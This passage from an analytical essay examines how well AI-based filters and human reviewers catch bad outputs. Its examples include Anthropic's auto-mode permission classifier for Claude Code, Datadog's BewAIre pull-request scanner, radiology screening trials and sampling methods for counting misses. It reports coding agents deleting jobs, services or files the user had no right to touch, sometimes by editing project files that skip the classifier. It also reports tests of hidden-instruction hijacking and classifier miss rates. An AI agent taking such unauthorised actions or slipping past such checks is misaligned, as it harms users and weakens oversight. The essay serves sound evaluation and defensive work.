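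The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the filter's weaknesses.

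Two other results are weaker evidence. Anthropic reviewed real sessions flagged by its safety systems and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The safety systems may also flag more harmless sessions in one mode than the other, which would change the percentages even if the amount of harm were the same.

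In the other test, the company Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents through instructions hidden in the material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, which is less than one in 720. The models resisted nearly every attempt without the filter, so it had almost nothing to catch.

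Gusto, a payroll company, reports that about 10% of its sessions include a blocked action, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the filter works. But false alarms alone could produce the same figure. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.4% of the harmless actions it checks, a session with 26 such actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

### An independent test with 81% missed

Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 and found a far higher miss rate. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete old branches or stored files. Many requests were deliberately vague about which items the user meant, and there were always similar items nearby that the user had no right to touch. A fixed rule determined which items each request covered, and an action counted as unsafe if it affected any others.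 A language model applied the rule to each action, and a human checker agreed with the model in 44 of 50 cases.

| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Safe actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits in the project | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| Actions that reached the classifier | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

The first row shows the effect of the second tier. Each simulated system kept its list of jobs, services or stored files in a file inside the project folder, and auto mode lets edits to such files through without a check. Agents that couldn't find the proper command for removing an item often edited the list instead. They were using whatever tool was available, not trying to evade the filter. These edits account for 49 of the 78 misses in the task of deleting stored files.

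The classifier also did badly on the actions that reached it, blocking 30% of the unsafe ones and 32% of the safe ones. Over the whole sample, a block was therefore no evidence that an action was unsafe. Blocks were informative for job cancellations, where auto mode stopped 15 of 32 unsafe actions and 6 of 57 safe ones. Among service restarts, it stopped 1 of 4 unsafe actions and 13 of 40 safe ones. Those false alarms arose partly because agents retried blocked restarts one at a time and were blocked again.

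Both the unchecked file edits and the classifier's errors are needed to explain the gap between 17% and 81%. If the classifier had missed only 17% of the unsafe actions that reached it, the overall miss rate would have been about 47%, because the file edits went unchecked. If every action had gone through the classifier and it had missed 70% of the unsafe ones, the overall rate would have been 70%.

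The classifier's higher miss rate probably comes from the choice of cases. Each of Anthropic's 52 actions had seemed wrong to someone. In the test by Ji and colleagues, an action could look ordinary and still be unsafe because the job belonged to the user's colleague. An agent can find out who owns a job by listing the jobs, but the classifier doesn't receive the result. Anthropic had warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the filter may let risky actions through if the user's intent is ambiguous or the agent has too little information about its environment. Ji and colleagues chose requests with that kind of ambiguity and say that their result doesn't contradict the 17%.

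Their 81% miss rate isn't a reliable estimate for ordinary work either. One task, deleting stored files, supplied 84 of the 142 unsafe actions, and without it the miss rate is 64%. A real company would usually keep its list of running jobs on a server, where an agent needs a command to change it. But many companies keep the settings of live systems in project files, where an unchecked edit could do damage.

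Anthropic has since changed parts of the filter. The classifier now runs on a newer model by default, and it blocks an agent from committing or pushing a change that, when run, would send secrets outside the repository. According to Anthropic, ordinary edits in the project folder still skip the classifier, except for edits to certain protected files. The rule on commits and pushes can catch a harmful edit later, but it doesn't help if the edit takes effect as soon as the agent saves the file.

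### Actions that an agent never tried

The tests so far used actions that somebody had chosen because they were dangerous, or that an agent happened to attempt. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured which unneeded actions a filter would permit if an agent tried them. They took 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work from a standard benchmark and listed actions that each task didn't need. They then had Claude Code propose these actions in auto mode and recorded which the filter allowed. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 5.

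Auto mode allowed 54% of the unneeded actions, or 30% when weighted by potential harm. The weights ran from 1 for reading something harmless to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. Four other defences, most of which set permissions for each task in advance, allowed 8% to 13% of the weighted total. Giving the agent every tool that a task needs, with no limit on how it uses them, would have allowed 36%.

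In return, auto mode refused far fewer legitimate actions. It refused between 4 and 8 of 316, depending on the run, while the other defences refused between 17 and 127. It lowered the share of completed tasks by only 3.4 percentage points, from 92.4% to 89.0%, while one of the other defences lowered it by 35 to 46 points. Anthropic has in effect set its threshold high, which suits a product that people leave running for hours.

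Most users wouldn't mind some unneeded actions, such as checking an account balance during a task that doesn't call for it. Sharma and colleagues also report a narrower measure, based on the attacks that come with the benchmark. Auto mode would have allowed every action needed for 74 of 581 attacks, or 13%. The filter's miss rate on the same set of tasks is therefore 13%, 30% or 54%, depending on what counts as bad.

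### Datadog's filter for malicious changes

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, built a two-stage filter for code changes intended to do harm, a much rarer kind of bad output. The company handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week and worries that tired reviewers will let a malicious one through. Its system, BewAIre, began as a single language model that read the edits in each pull request and labelled them malicious or benign.

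The main difficulty was false alarms. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, reports that an early prototype wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless changes, which would mean about 1,000 false alarms a week. Over six months, they cut the rate to below 0.03%, or about three a week. They told the model about recurring mistakes, excluded code patterns known to be safe and collected better examples. They also ran the system for several months without relying on it, while security staff checked whether each alarm was true or false.

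Checking every alarm shows how many were false, but it can't reveal misses, because nobody investigates the changes that raised no alarm. To measure misses, the team needed a test set of known attacks, simulated attacks and harmless changes. It reports a *balanced accuracy* (the average of the recall and the share of harmless changes that the system clears) of more than 93.5%. If the system clears practically all harmless changes, the recall could be as low as 87%.

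Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, in *From single pull requests to full software packages*, describe how Datadog then split the check into two stages. In the first stage, the filter, an older or smaller language model reads the edits. If it finds nothing suspicious, the check ends. Otherwise, a stronger model investigates and can open other files, read earlier versions of the change, look up the author's history and compare the external software in the change with databases of known problems.

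On 690 test changes, the second stage cut false alarms from 17 to 0 and raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86%, which corresponds to a drop from 18 errors to 1. The single check and the two-stage version must therefore each have missed one malicious change, so the second stage apparently removed the false alarms without causing any more misses. We can't work out the recall, because Doutre and colleagues don't say how many of the 690 changes were malicious.

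The system could also raise false alarms in use even though it raised none in the test. Suppose 650 of the changes were harmless. If the true false positive rate were 0.46%, the system would have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on those 650, since 0.9954⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. The test therefore can't rule out rates up to about 0.46%, which would mean about 46 false alarms a week at nearly 10,000 changes a week. If one malicious change arrived each week, only about 2% of the alarms would be real.

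The actual number of false alarms is probably lower. Datadog regularly adds new false alarms to its examples, so the test set probably contains more misleading changes than ordinary work does. The 17 false alarms in the test amount to a rate of about 2.6%, nearly a hundred times the 0.03% that Lamb and colleagues reported for the single check. With three false alarms a week in the same scenario, one alarm in four would be real.

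### What it costs to scan a package

Datadog next used BewAIre to scan *packages*, ready-made pieces of software that programmers build into their own. A package can be too long for the investigating model to read at once. The team tried several solutions, and the best was to give the model an outline of the package and let it choose which files to open. This raised the share of malicious packages that the system identified correctly, counting technical failures as errors, from 94.1% to 95.2%. The updated system detected 95.5% of the confirmed malicious packages in Datadog's collection. All of these were already known, so the detection rate for undiscovered malicious packages could be lower.

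Doutre and colleagues estimated the cost per package on the assumption that the filter clears 95% of them.

| Package size | Filter | Investigation alone | Filter, then investigation of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (5,000 tokens) | $0.016 | $0.17 | $0.025 |
| 90th percentile (87,000 tokens) | $0.038 | $0.686 | $0.072 |

For the median package, the last column is 0.016 + 0.05 × 0.17 ≈ $0.025, about a seventh of the cost of investigating every package. The filter accounts for two-thirds of that amount, so clearing more packages would save little. If the filter cleared only 80% of packages, the cost would double to $0.05.

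The assumed 95% may be too high for large packages. BewAIre splits long inputs into pieces and flags the whole input if it flags any piece. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of pieces, independently, it would send 18% of harmless 20-piece packages on for investigation. Large packages, which take the most work to investigate, would then also need investigation most often.

Scanning is fast as well as affordable. BewAIre looks for new versions of widely used packages every ten minutes and detected a compromised release of node-ipc within five minutes. Security researchers check each package it flags, and Datadog published the node-ipc finding to customers less than 50 minutes after detection.

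### Retries, engineers and early clearance

When auto mode raises a false alarm, the agent has to make another attempt, but a false alarm from BewAIre goes to a security engineer. At auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4%, Datadog would get about 40 false alarms a week. If each took 15 minutes, reviewing them would take an engineer ten hours. At the 8.5% rate of auto mode's first stage, there would be 850 false alarms and more than 200 hours of work. BewAIre therefore needs a far lower false positive rate than a filter whose alarms go back to an agent. But an engineer can also recognise and record false alarms, which gives Datadog the examples it needs to improve the system. In auto mode, the agent usually takes another route and nobody finds out whether the block was justified.

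The two systems also skip different checks when the first stage clears an output. Auto mode's stages work from the same text, so it skips only the second stage's more careful reasoning. Datadog's second stage gathers new evidence, so the first stage may clear a change that can only be recognised as malicious with that evidence. This happened with changes containing web addresses that imitated Datadog's own. The investigating model could have checked the addresses, but the filter treated them as genuine and cleared the changes. Datadog solved the problem by adding a simple program that compares every address with a list of known imitations before the filter reads the change.

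The team could fix this gap because it had noticed it. The best protection against an unnoticed gap is another check that doesn't depend on the filter. Datadog's *BewAIre* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, describes the system as a guide for human reviewers, so a reviewer can still spot a problem in a pull request that the filter clears. Auto mode, however, replaces the person who used to approve each action. Someone can still review an edit later, but a command that deletes data will already have run. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

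## How well do people judge what reaches them?

Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes actions assumes that a person who looks at a bad action will recognise it. The expert is the last stage of a cascade, so a bad output that they fail to recognise gets through however good the earlier stages are. If an expert recognises only one bad output in seven, a filter with 83% recall and the expert together stop 12% of bad outputs, and a perfect filter would raise that to only 14%.

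### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Anthropic measured a rate of roughly one in seven in its study of 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or rejected its permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

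Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of them. Anthropic also compared the two command by command, with the results shown in the following table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having these testers check the commands the classifier allowed would have caught 6 more and raised recall from 89.0% to 89.6%. Letting them overrule its blocks would have been far worse, because they would have released 800 of the 937 commands it was right to block. The figure of 800 is probably too high, since nobody had told the testers that a classifier objected to the command, and a warning might have made them look harder.

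Early in a session, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they rejected about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit would explain the drop, but so would a difference between people, if the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who worked fastest. Anthropic doesn't state whether it randomized the planted command's position.

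The setting was artificial, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk. They were also approving commands in the middle of another task, which differs from auditing a queue. In real use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits before it starts work. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they suggest that people do read when they can see they are making a real decision. Anthropic also makes the product that did better, and it published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The programmer Simon Willison points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

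The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how well an expert would judge a short queue of suspicious changes, but it shows how low reviewer recall can fall when people face a long run of harmless requests.

### Rare targets are easier to miss

Psychologists have studied such long runs with visual-search tasks, in which people look at one picture after another and report whether each contains a target. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, where prevalence means the base rate. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same pattern with letters, driving hazards, luggage and medical images.

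It also affects experts at their ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms with known diagnoses, half of them showing cancer, into the workload of 14 radiologists at a city hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting, with a cancer share of 50%.

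| | Share of cancers among the cases | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Single sitting | 50% | 12% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the experiment found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were visible. The clinic and the experiment differed in more than the base rate. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should be more motivated with real patients, which would lead them to miss fewer cancers in the clinic.

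When targets are rare, people seem to demand more evidence before they report one, much as a team does when it raises a filter's threshold. They therefore miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. They may also stop searching sooner. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people's threshold was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly differed. Professionals shifted about as much as novices.

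A change of threshold may not fully explain the gap in the radiologists' recall. If we assume bell-shaped scores with equal spread for healthy and cancerous cases, accepting 27% false alarms instead of 20% should have raised recall from 70% to about 77%, but it rose to 88%. With only 50 cancers, chance could explain the rest, but the radiologists may also have paid closer attention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

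Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every picture whether they had been right. Code reviewers seldom find out that quickly, so the shift may be weaker for them. But the shift also grew with the difference in prevalence, which could make it larger in code review. Most of the experiments used rates of 2% to 5% and few went below 1%, while about 0.2% of changes at Meta cause incidents. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which suggests that the published average may be too high.

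### Does a richer queue make better reviewers?

If people miss fewer bad outputs when they meet more of them, a cascade helps the experts twice. It puts more bad outputs in front of them, and it may raise the share that they recognise. Earlier we treated reviewer recall as fixed and concluded that a filter can only lose catches when experts have time to read everything. With a recall that depends on the queue, the filter comes out ahead if

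filter's recall × reviewer recall with the filter > reviewer recall without it

The radiologists' recall rose from 70% to 88% with a queue in which half the cases were bad. If the same gain applied to code, it would justify any filter that keeps more than 80% of bad outputs. The two-stage filter in our running example starts from a base rate of 0.1% and produces a queue that is only 17% bad. If the gain in recall is proportional to prevalence, experts would recognise about 76% of the bad outputs in that queue. The filter and the experts together would then stop 63% of all bad outputs, less than the 70% that experts would stop by reading all 100,000 outputs.

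No team can read every output. With 500 reviews, the filter raises the number of bad outputs that experts see from 0.5 to 83. The better recall also helps, but it adds less than a tenth to what they find, so it is a weak reason to build a cascade.

There seems to be no study in which code reviewers read the same flawed changes in queues with different shares of bad ones. The closest experiment changed what reviewers expected. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 developers the same 160-line change with two planted security flaws. The code wrote users' passwords to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, a method attackers can break.

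| Instruction | Found the password in the log | Found the weak method |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 3% | 21% |
| Review it for security | 46% | 61% |

Averaged over both flaws, one added instruction raised reviewer recall from 12% to 54%. Braz and colleagues report this as "eight times", which is a ratio of odds. Adding a security checklist to the instruction made no further difference, even when the checklist listed only items relevant to the code change under review. Everyone reviewed flawed code, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the instruction would lead reviewers to object to sound code.

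However, developers who expect a flaw can still miss it if they don't know what to look for. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 45% of 146 developers found a planted flaw without help, and another 14% found it once they learned that the code contained one. The other 41% still missed it. Nearly all of them had been given code with the less familiar of two flaws, a missing check on a quantity. The better-known flaw was SQL injection, which lets an attacker enter database commands into a form.

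These results favour telling reviewers why a change is in their queue. A filter that flags a change for a possible password leak could give the reviewer much the same help as the instruction did. But the reviewer might then look only for leaks. The 2022 experiment didn't measure this risk, because none of its developers had a misleading instruction.

### Planting known targets

A team can also plant bad outputs so that they make up a larger share of what reviewers see. Airports similarly add pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags, and tell the screener afterwards. They do this mainly to train staff and monitor their performance, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

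In one study, students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 pictures, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 more pictures with a T and gave feedback on those, the students found more of the Ts in the original pictures, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from seeing targets more often, not from the feedback. Several other remedies had failed in earlier studies, including making people wait before they answered and showing them which parts of the picture they had not looked at.

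The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. When people searched for both T and O, planting mostly Ts mainly helped them find Ts. This suggests that planting password leaks in code would do little to help reviewers notice faulty calculations. At the experiment's ratio, planting would also use one review in six on a change that the team already knew was bad.

### Reviewers who get used to AI code

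Reviewers' thresholds may also drift as they gain experience with a source of code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

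Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. Reviewers had not simply become more lenient, because approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months of 2025. The agents' pull requests had not become smaller either. But the agents received updates during those months, and reviewers should approve more of an agent's work if it gets better. The fall in comments doesn't show which explanation is right, because a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to comment on. To distinguish habit from well-founded trust, we would need to know how many of the approved changes were bad.

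Many reviewers say they do the opposite. In the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 62.5% of respondents said they had adopted deeper checks for AI-written pull requests, such as running the code themselves. Both could be true of different people, or of the same people at different times. Self-reports may also differ from what people do, since Claude Code's testers would presumably have said that they read the prompts, whether or not they did.

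### Fewer changes, better-chosen reviewers

After Vercel gave reviewers lighter workloads and risk labels, the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose more than fourfold. The labels alone could explain much of this. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, telling reviewers to think about security had an effect of about the same size, with no change in workload.

Some reviewers did not become more careful. Vercel reports that they rubber-stamped 11.9% of high-risk changes, compared with 12.4% before. The flagged change that caused an incident altered how the site redirects visitors. A person had approved it, so the failure was in the last stage. One case isn't enough to estimate the reviewers' recall, but it shows that they can miss a problem even when the change is correctly flagged and the queue is shorter.

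Meta's trial of an extra reviewer for risky changes gives firmer evidence because it randomly selected which changes got one. Besides the effects on abandoned changes and risk scores, Paraspatki and colleagues found 6% more comments and 9% more long comments. Reviewers spent only 1% more time actively reading and did not reject significantly more changes. Code authors withdrew or reworked their changes instead, perhaps in response to the comments or to the warning that came with the extra reviewer.

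Engineers complained that the system often picked reviewers who lacked the relevant background. Meta therefore built a new one that gives more weight to recent work on the same files and with the same author, and compared the two on 5,372 of its riskiest changes. The reviewers chosen by the new system wrote 9.9% more comments and accepted 7.8% more changes, and reading time rose by 10.8%. Neither the share of changes that authors abandoned nor the share that ended up below the risk threshold differed significantly. Better-matched reviewers were more engaged, but Meta has not shown that they stop more bad changes, and the extra acceptances could even mean that they stop fewer.

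### A randomised trial in breast screening

The best evidence on using machines to triage cases for scarce experts comes from medicine, where researchers can count the cases the experts missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, the standard procedure. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read it and helped them detect suspicious areas.

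| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

*Interval cancers* are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. The difference in their number could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI would not make them more than 20% more common, and it did. The medical news service ecancer reported in January 2026 that interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. Sending every mammogram to one reader instead of two would have cut it by 50%, so nearly nine in ten mammograms must have had a single reader.

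The figures imply a base rate of 0.7% to 0.8%, higher than the rate of incidents at Meta and lower than the rate of reverts at Vercel. They also imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. There were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI, so most of the 1.4 extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Early detection may still have helped these women, but recall rose mainly because screening found more cancers, and much less because fewer turned up later.

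The trial is good evidence that a machine can redistribute experts' attention at a low base rate without lowering the quality of screening. It doesn't separate the effect of triage from the effect of helping radiologists read the images. It also gives less support for skipping human review than a company might want, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The AI system decided which mammograms got a second reader, whereas RADAR and Vercel's classifier decide which code changes get no human reviewer.

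Radiologists also read mammograms as a dedicated task, and the images all have the same format. Programmers review code between other jobs and may need to understand a large system to judge a small edit. New models can make new kinds of mistakes, and an attacker can study a filter and write code to pass it, whereas tumours don't change in response to detection software. A missed cancer usually produces symptoms that lead to a diagnosis, but a faulty change can stay in use for years without anyone tracing the problems it causes back to the review.

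## How can missed defects be counted when almost everything is cleared?

Experts normally label only the outputs in their queue, so they don't see the defects that the filter missed. In the earlier example of 100,000 outputs a week, the two-stage filter sends 483 to the experts, who find 83 bad ones. It clears the other 99,517, of which 17 are bad, but a real team wouldn't know that number. Judging by the experts' labels alone, the filter has perfect recall, because it flagged every bad output they found. The labels would be the same if the cleared outputs included 900 bad ones, but recall would be about 8% and the base rate almost 1% instead of 0.1%.

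### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only people with a positive result have the definitive test, the first test's recall comes out too high. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example of screening 500 patients for cancer. The last column scales up the biopsy results to the whole of each group.

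| Scan | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of the others. Scaling each group's biopsy results up to all its patients gives about 67 detected cancers out of 117, a recall of 57%. The false positive rate improves from 42% to 9%.

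The corrected figure depends heavily on the five cancers that biopsies found in people with normal scans. If the biopsies had found two, the corrected recall would be 77%, and if they had found none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100% because it had found no misses. A single miss would have lowered the figure to 70%. Scaling up removes the bias, but the estimate stays unreliable when the checks find very few misses.

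### What it means to find nothing

A software team can deal with verification bias by having experts read a random sample of cleared outputs. If a share p of them is bad, the chance that a sample of n contains no bad output is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the *rule of three*. When a sample contains no bad outputs, the upper 95% limit on their true share is

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Suppose the experts spend all 500 of a week's reviews on cleared outputs and none on the queue. They can expect to find 500 × 17/99,517 ≈ 0.085 bad outputs, so about 92% of the time they will find none. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the share of cleared outputs that are bad, or 597 a week. They would then know only that the filter's recall is probably above 12%.

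For a 95% chance of finding even one miss, they would need about 17,500 reviews, or 35 weeks of work. (If they drew them all from one week's outputs and read none twice, about 16,100 would be enough.)

The same reasoning applies to Vercel's count of zero reverts among 671 changes that skipped review. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.45% on the revert rate, a little below the 0.6% that Vercel calculated with the more cautious Wilson interval. If the true rate were 0.39%, as in the reviewed group, 671 changes would still produce no reverts about 7% of the time. The reviewed group's rate is also uncertain, since 2 reverts among 513 changes are compatible with true rates from about 0.1% to 1.4%. The result makes a large increase in reverts unlikely, but it can't show that skipping review is as safe as reviewing. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 unreviewed changes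 without a revert, which Vercel could collect in about three months at its current pace.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting a count of zero. The same question applies to Vercel's limit, which covers reverts rather than defects. If developers revert only one in four defective changes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the defect rate.

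Reviewers' objections also suggest that reverts miss some problems. Reviewers asked for changes on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. If that is a share of all 1,184, it comes to about 11, compared with two reverts. Only 513 of the pull requests were reviewed, and at the rate of 11 in 513, reviewers would have objected to about 14 of the 671 that skipped review. Some of those objections would have been matters of taste. Since people chose which changes to have reviewed, reviewing a random sample of the rest would give a less biased estimate.

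### Sampling the likelier misses more often

Random sampling uses most reviews on outputs that are almost certainly good. *Stratified sampling* divides the cleared outputs into groups and samples the riskier groups more heavily. Our two-stage filter already divides them into outputs that the first stage cleared and outputs that the first stage flagged but the second cleared. The table shows what to expect from 250 reviews in each group.

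| Group | Cleared outputs | Bad outputs | Expected finds | Weight of each find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first stage only | 8,102 | 10.4 | 0.32 | 32 |
| Cleared by the first stage | 91,415 | 6.6 | 0.02 | 366 |

The weight corrects for the unequal sampling. An output with a 1 in 32 chance of selection stands for 32 outputs like it, so each find counts as 32. In general,

estimated misses = sum of 1 ÷ (chance of selection), over all the bad outputs found

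These *inverse-probability weights* make the estimate right on average, even if the risk score is poor, as long as every output has some chance of selection.

Splitting the reviews this way finds four times as many bad outputs as random sampling, but it hardly improves the estimate of how many were missed. The true number is 17, and the standard error (the typical size of the error) falls only from about 58 to 52. Most of the uncertainty comes from the second group, where each bad output found adds 366 to the estimate. The best split puts about 73% of the reviews in that group, although they seldom find a bad output. The standard error is still 48.

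A more detailed risk score can help more. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divided cases into groups and sampled by score within each group. On 342,035 cases from an Amazon classifier with an error rate of 0.44%, 500 labels chosen this way gave an estimate as precise as about 3,200 random labels would have. With 2,500 labels, sampling by score alone did slightly better than combining it with groups. On a small set of breast cancer data, a poorly chosen score made sampling by score alone slightly worse than random sampling. The Amazon classifier's error rate was also about 26 times the rate of misses in our example, so labeling its cases turned up errors far more often than it would in ours.

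Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, and a small constant keeps the chance above zero. For the same number of labels, this finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. Giving the score too much weight can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the confidence interval almost three times as wide as with the plain score.

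### Correcting the flag rate

A team can also estimate the base rate from the share of outputs that its filter flags, if it knows the filter's error rates. With base rate p, recall s and false positive rate f, the filter flags a share q = ps + (1 − p)f. Solving for p gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*:

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

In our example, the filter flags 0.4826% of outputs, so p = (0.4826 − 0.4) ÷ (83 − 0.4) = 0.1%, the correct base rate. But this estimate is reliable only if the team knows the false positive rate very precisely. The 0.4% comes from 40 false alarms in 10,000 of Anthropic's test actions, which is compatible with true rates from about 0.29% to 0.54%. The formula gives about 230 bad outputs a week at 0.29% and a negative number at 0.54%.

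Medical tests have the same difficulty. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the test's false positive rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

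Experts make mistakes too, so their labels need the same correction. If they recognise two-thirds of the bad outputs in a sample of 17,500 and wrongly reject 1 in 1,000 good ones, they would report about 2 real misses and 17 false ones. A second expert should therefore check every reported miss, which takes little time because there are so few.

Experts who label the whole queue can count the filter's false alarms directly. If they also recognise every bad output there, the correction becomes

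all bad outputs = bad outputs found in the queue ÷ recall

Dividing the number of defects found by the filter's recall gives the total number of defects. With 83 found and a recall of 83%, the total is 100. Once the team has counted the defects it found, it needs only the filter's recall, which it can't work out from the queue.

### Planting known defects

A team can measure recall directly by planting outputs it knows are bad and counting how many the filter flags. If the filter flags 83 of 100 planted defects, its recall on defects of that kind is probably between 74% and 89%. With 83 real bad outputs in the queue, that range implies between about 10 and 28 misses a week. The test takes expert time only to make the defects, unless the team also wants to test its reviewers. The team also has to keep the planted changes from going live.

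The estimate is reliable only to the extent that planted defects resemble real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) notes that bugs inserted by a program may have odd variable names or fit badly with the surrounding code, which could make them easier to notice.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared how often language models miss real and planted bugs in code that describes computer chips. Twelve models reviewed 42 designs, each in a correct version, a version with a real mistake by an AI code generator, and a version with one small planted error. They missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the planted one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). A team that estimated its misses from the planted bugs would have expected about a third of the real number. Mahmud suggests that real bugs are harder to spot because they sit in code that a model generated to look right, while a planted error changes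 one visible detail.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a much larger gap. The best of five models had an F1 score of 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real pull requests. But the real changes had a median length of 117 lines, compared with 5 for the planted ones. Kumar and colleagues also derived the real bugs' locations automatically from later fixes, which can include unrelated tidying. Mahmud's comparison is more informative because it held the design constant.

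Planted defects can also be harder to catch than real ones, for example if the team designs them to get past the filter. Some test cases may not be defects. Mahmud found that 6 of 120 supposedly faulty designs failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the missed bugs in the full set, so leaving them in would have made the reviewers look much worse.

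Old defects from the company's own records are more realistic than planted ones, but they include only the kinds somebody eventually noticed. A sensible test would mix the two and report recall separately for each kind. The team would still need some random checks, because nobody can plant a kind of defect they haven't thought of.

### How many reviews should go to random checks?

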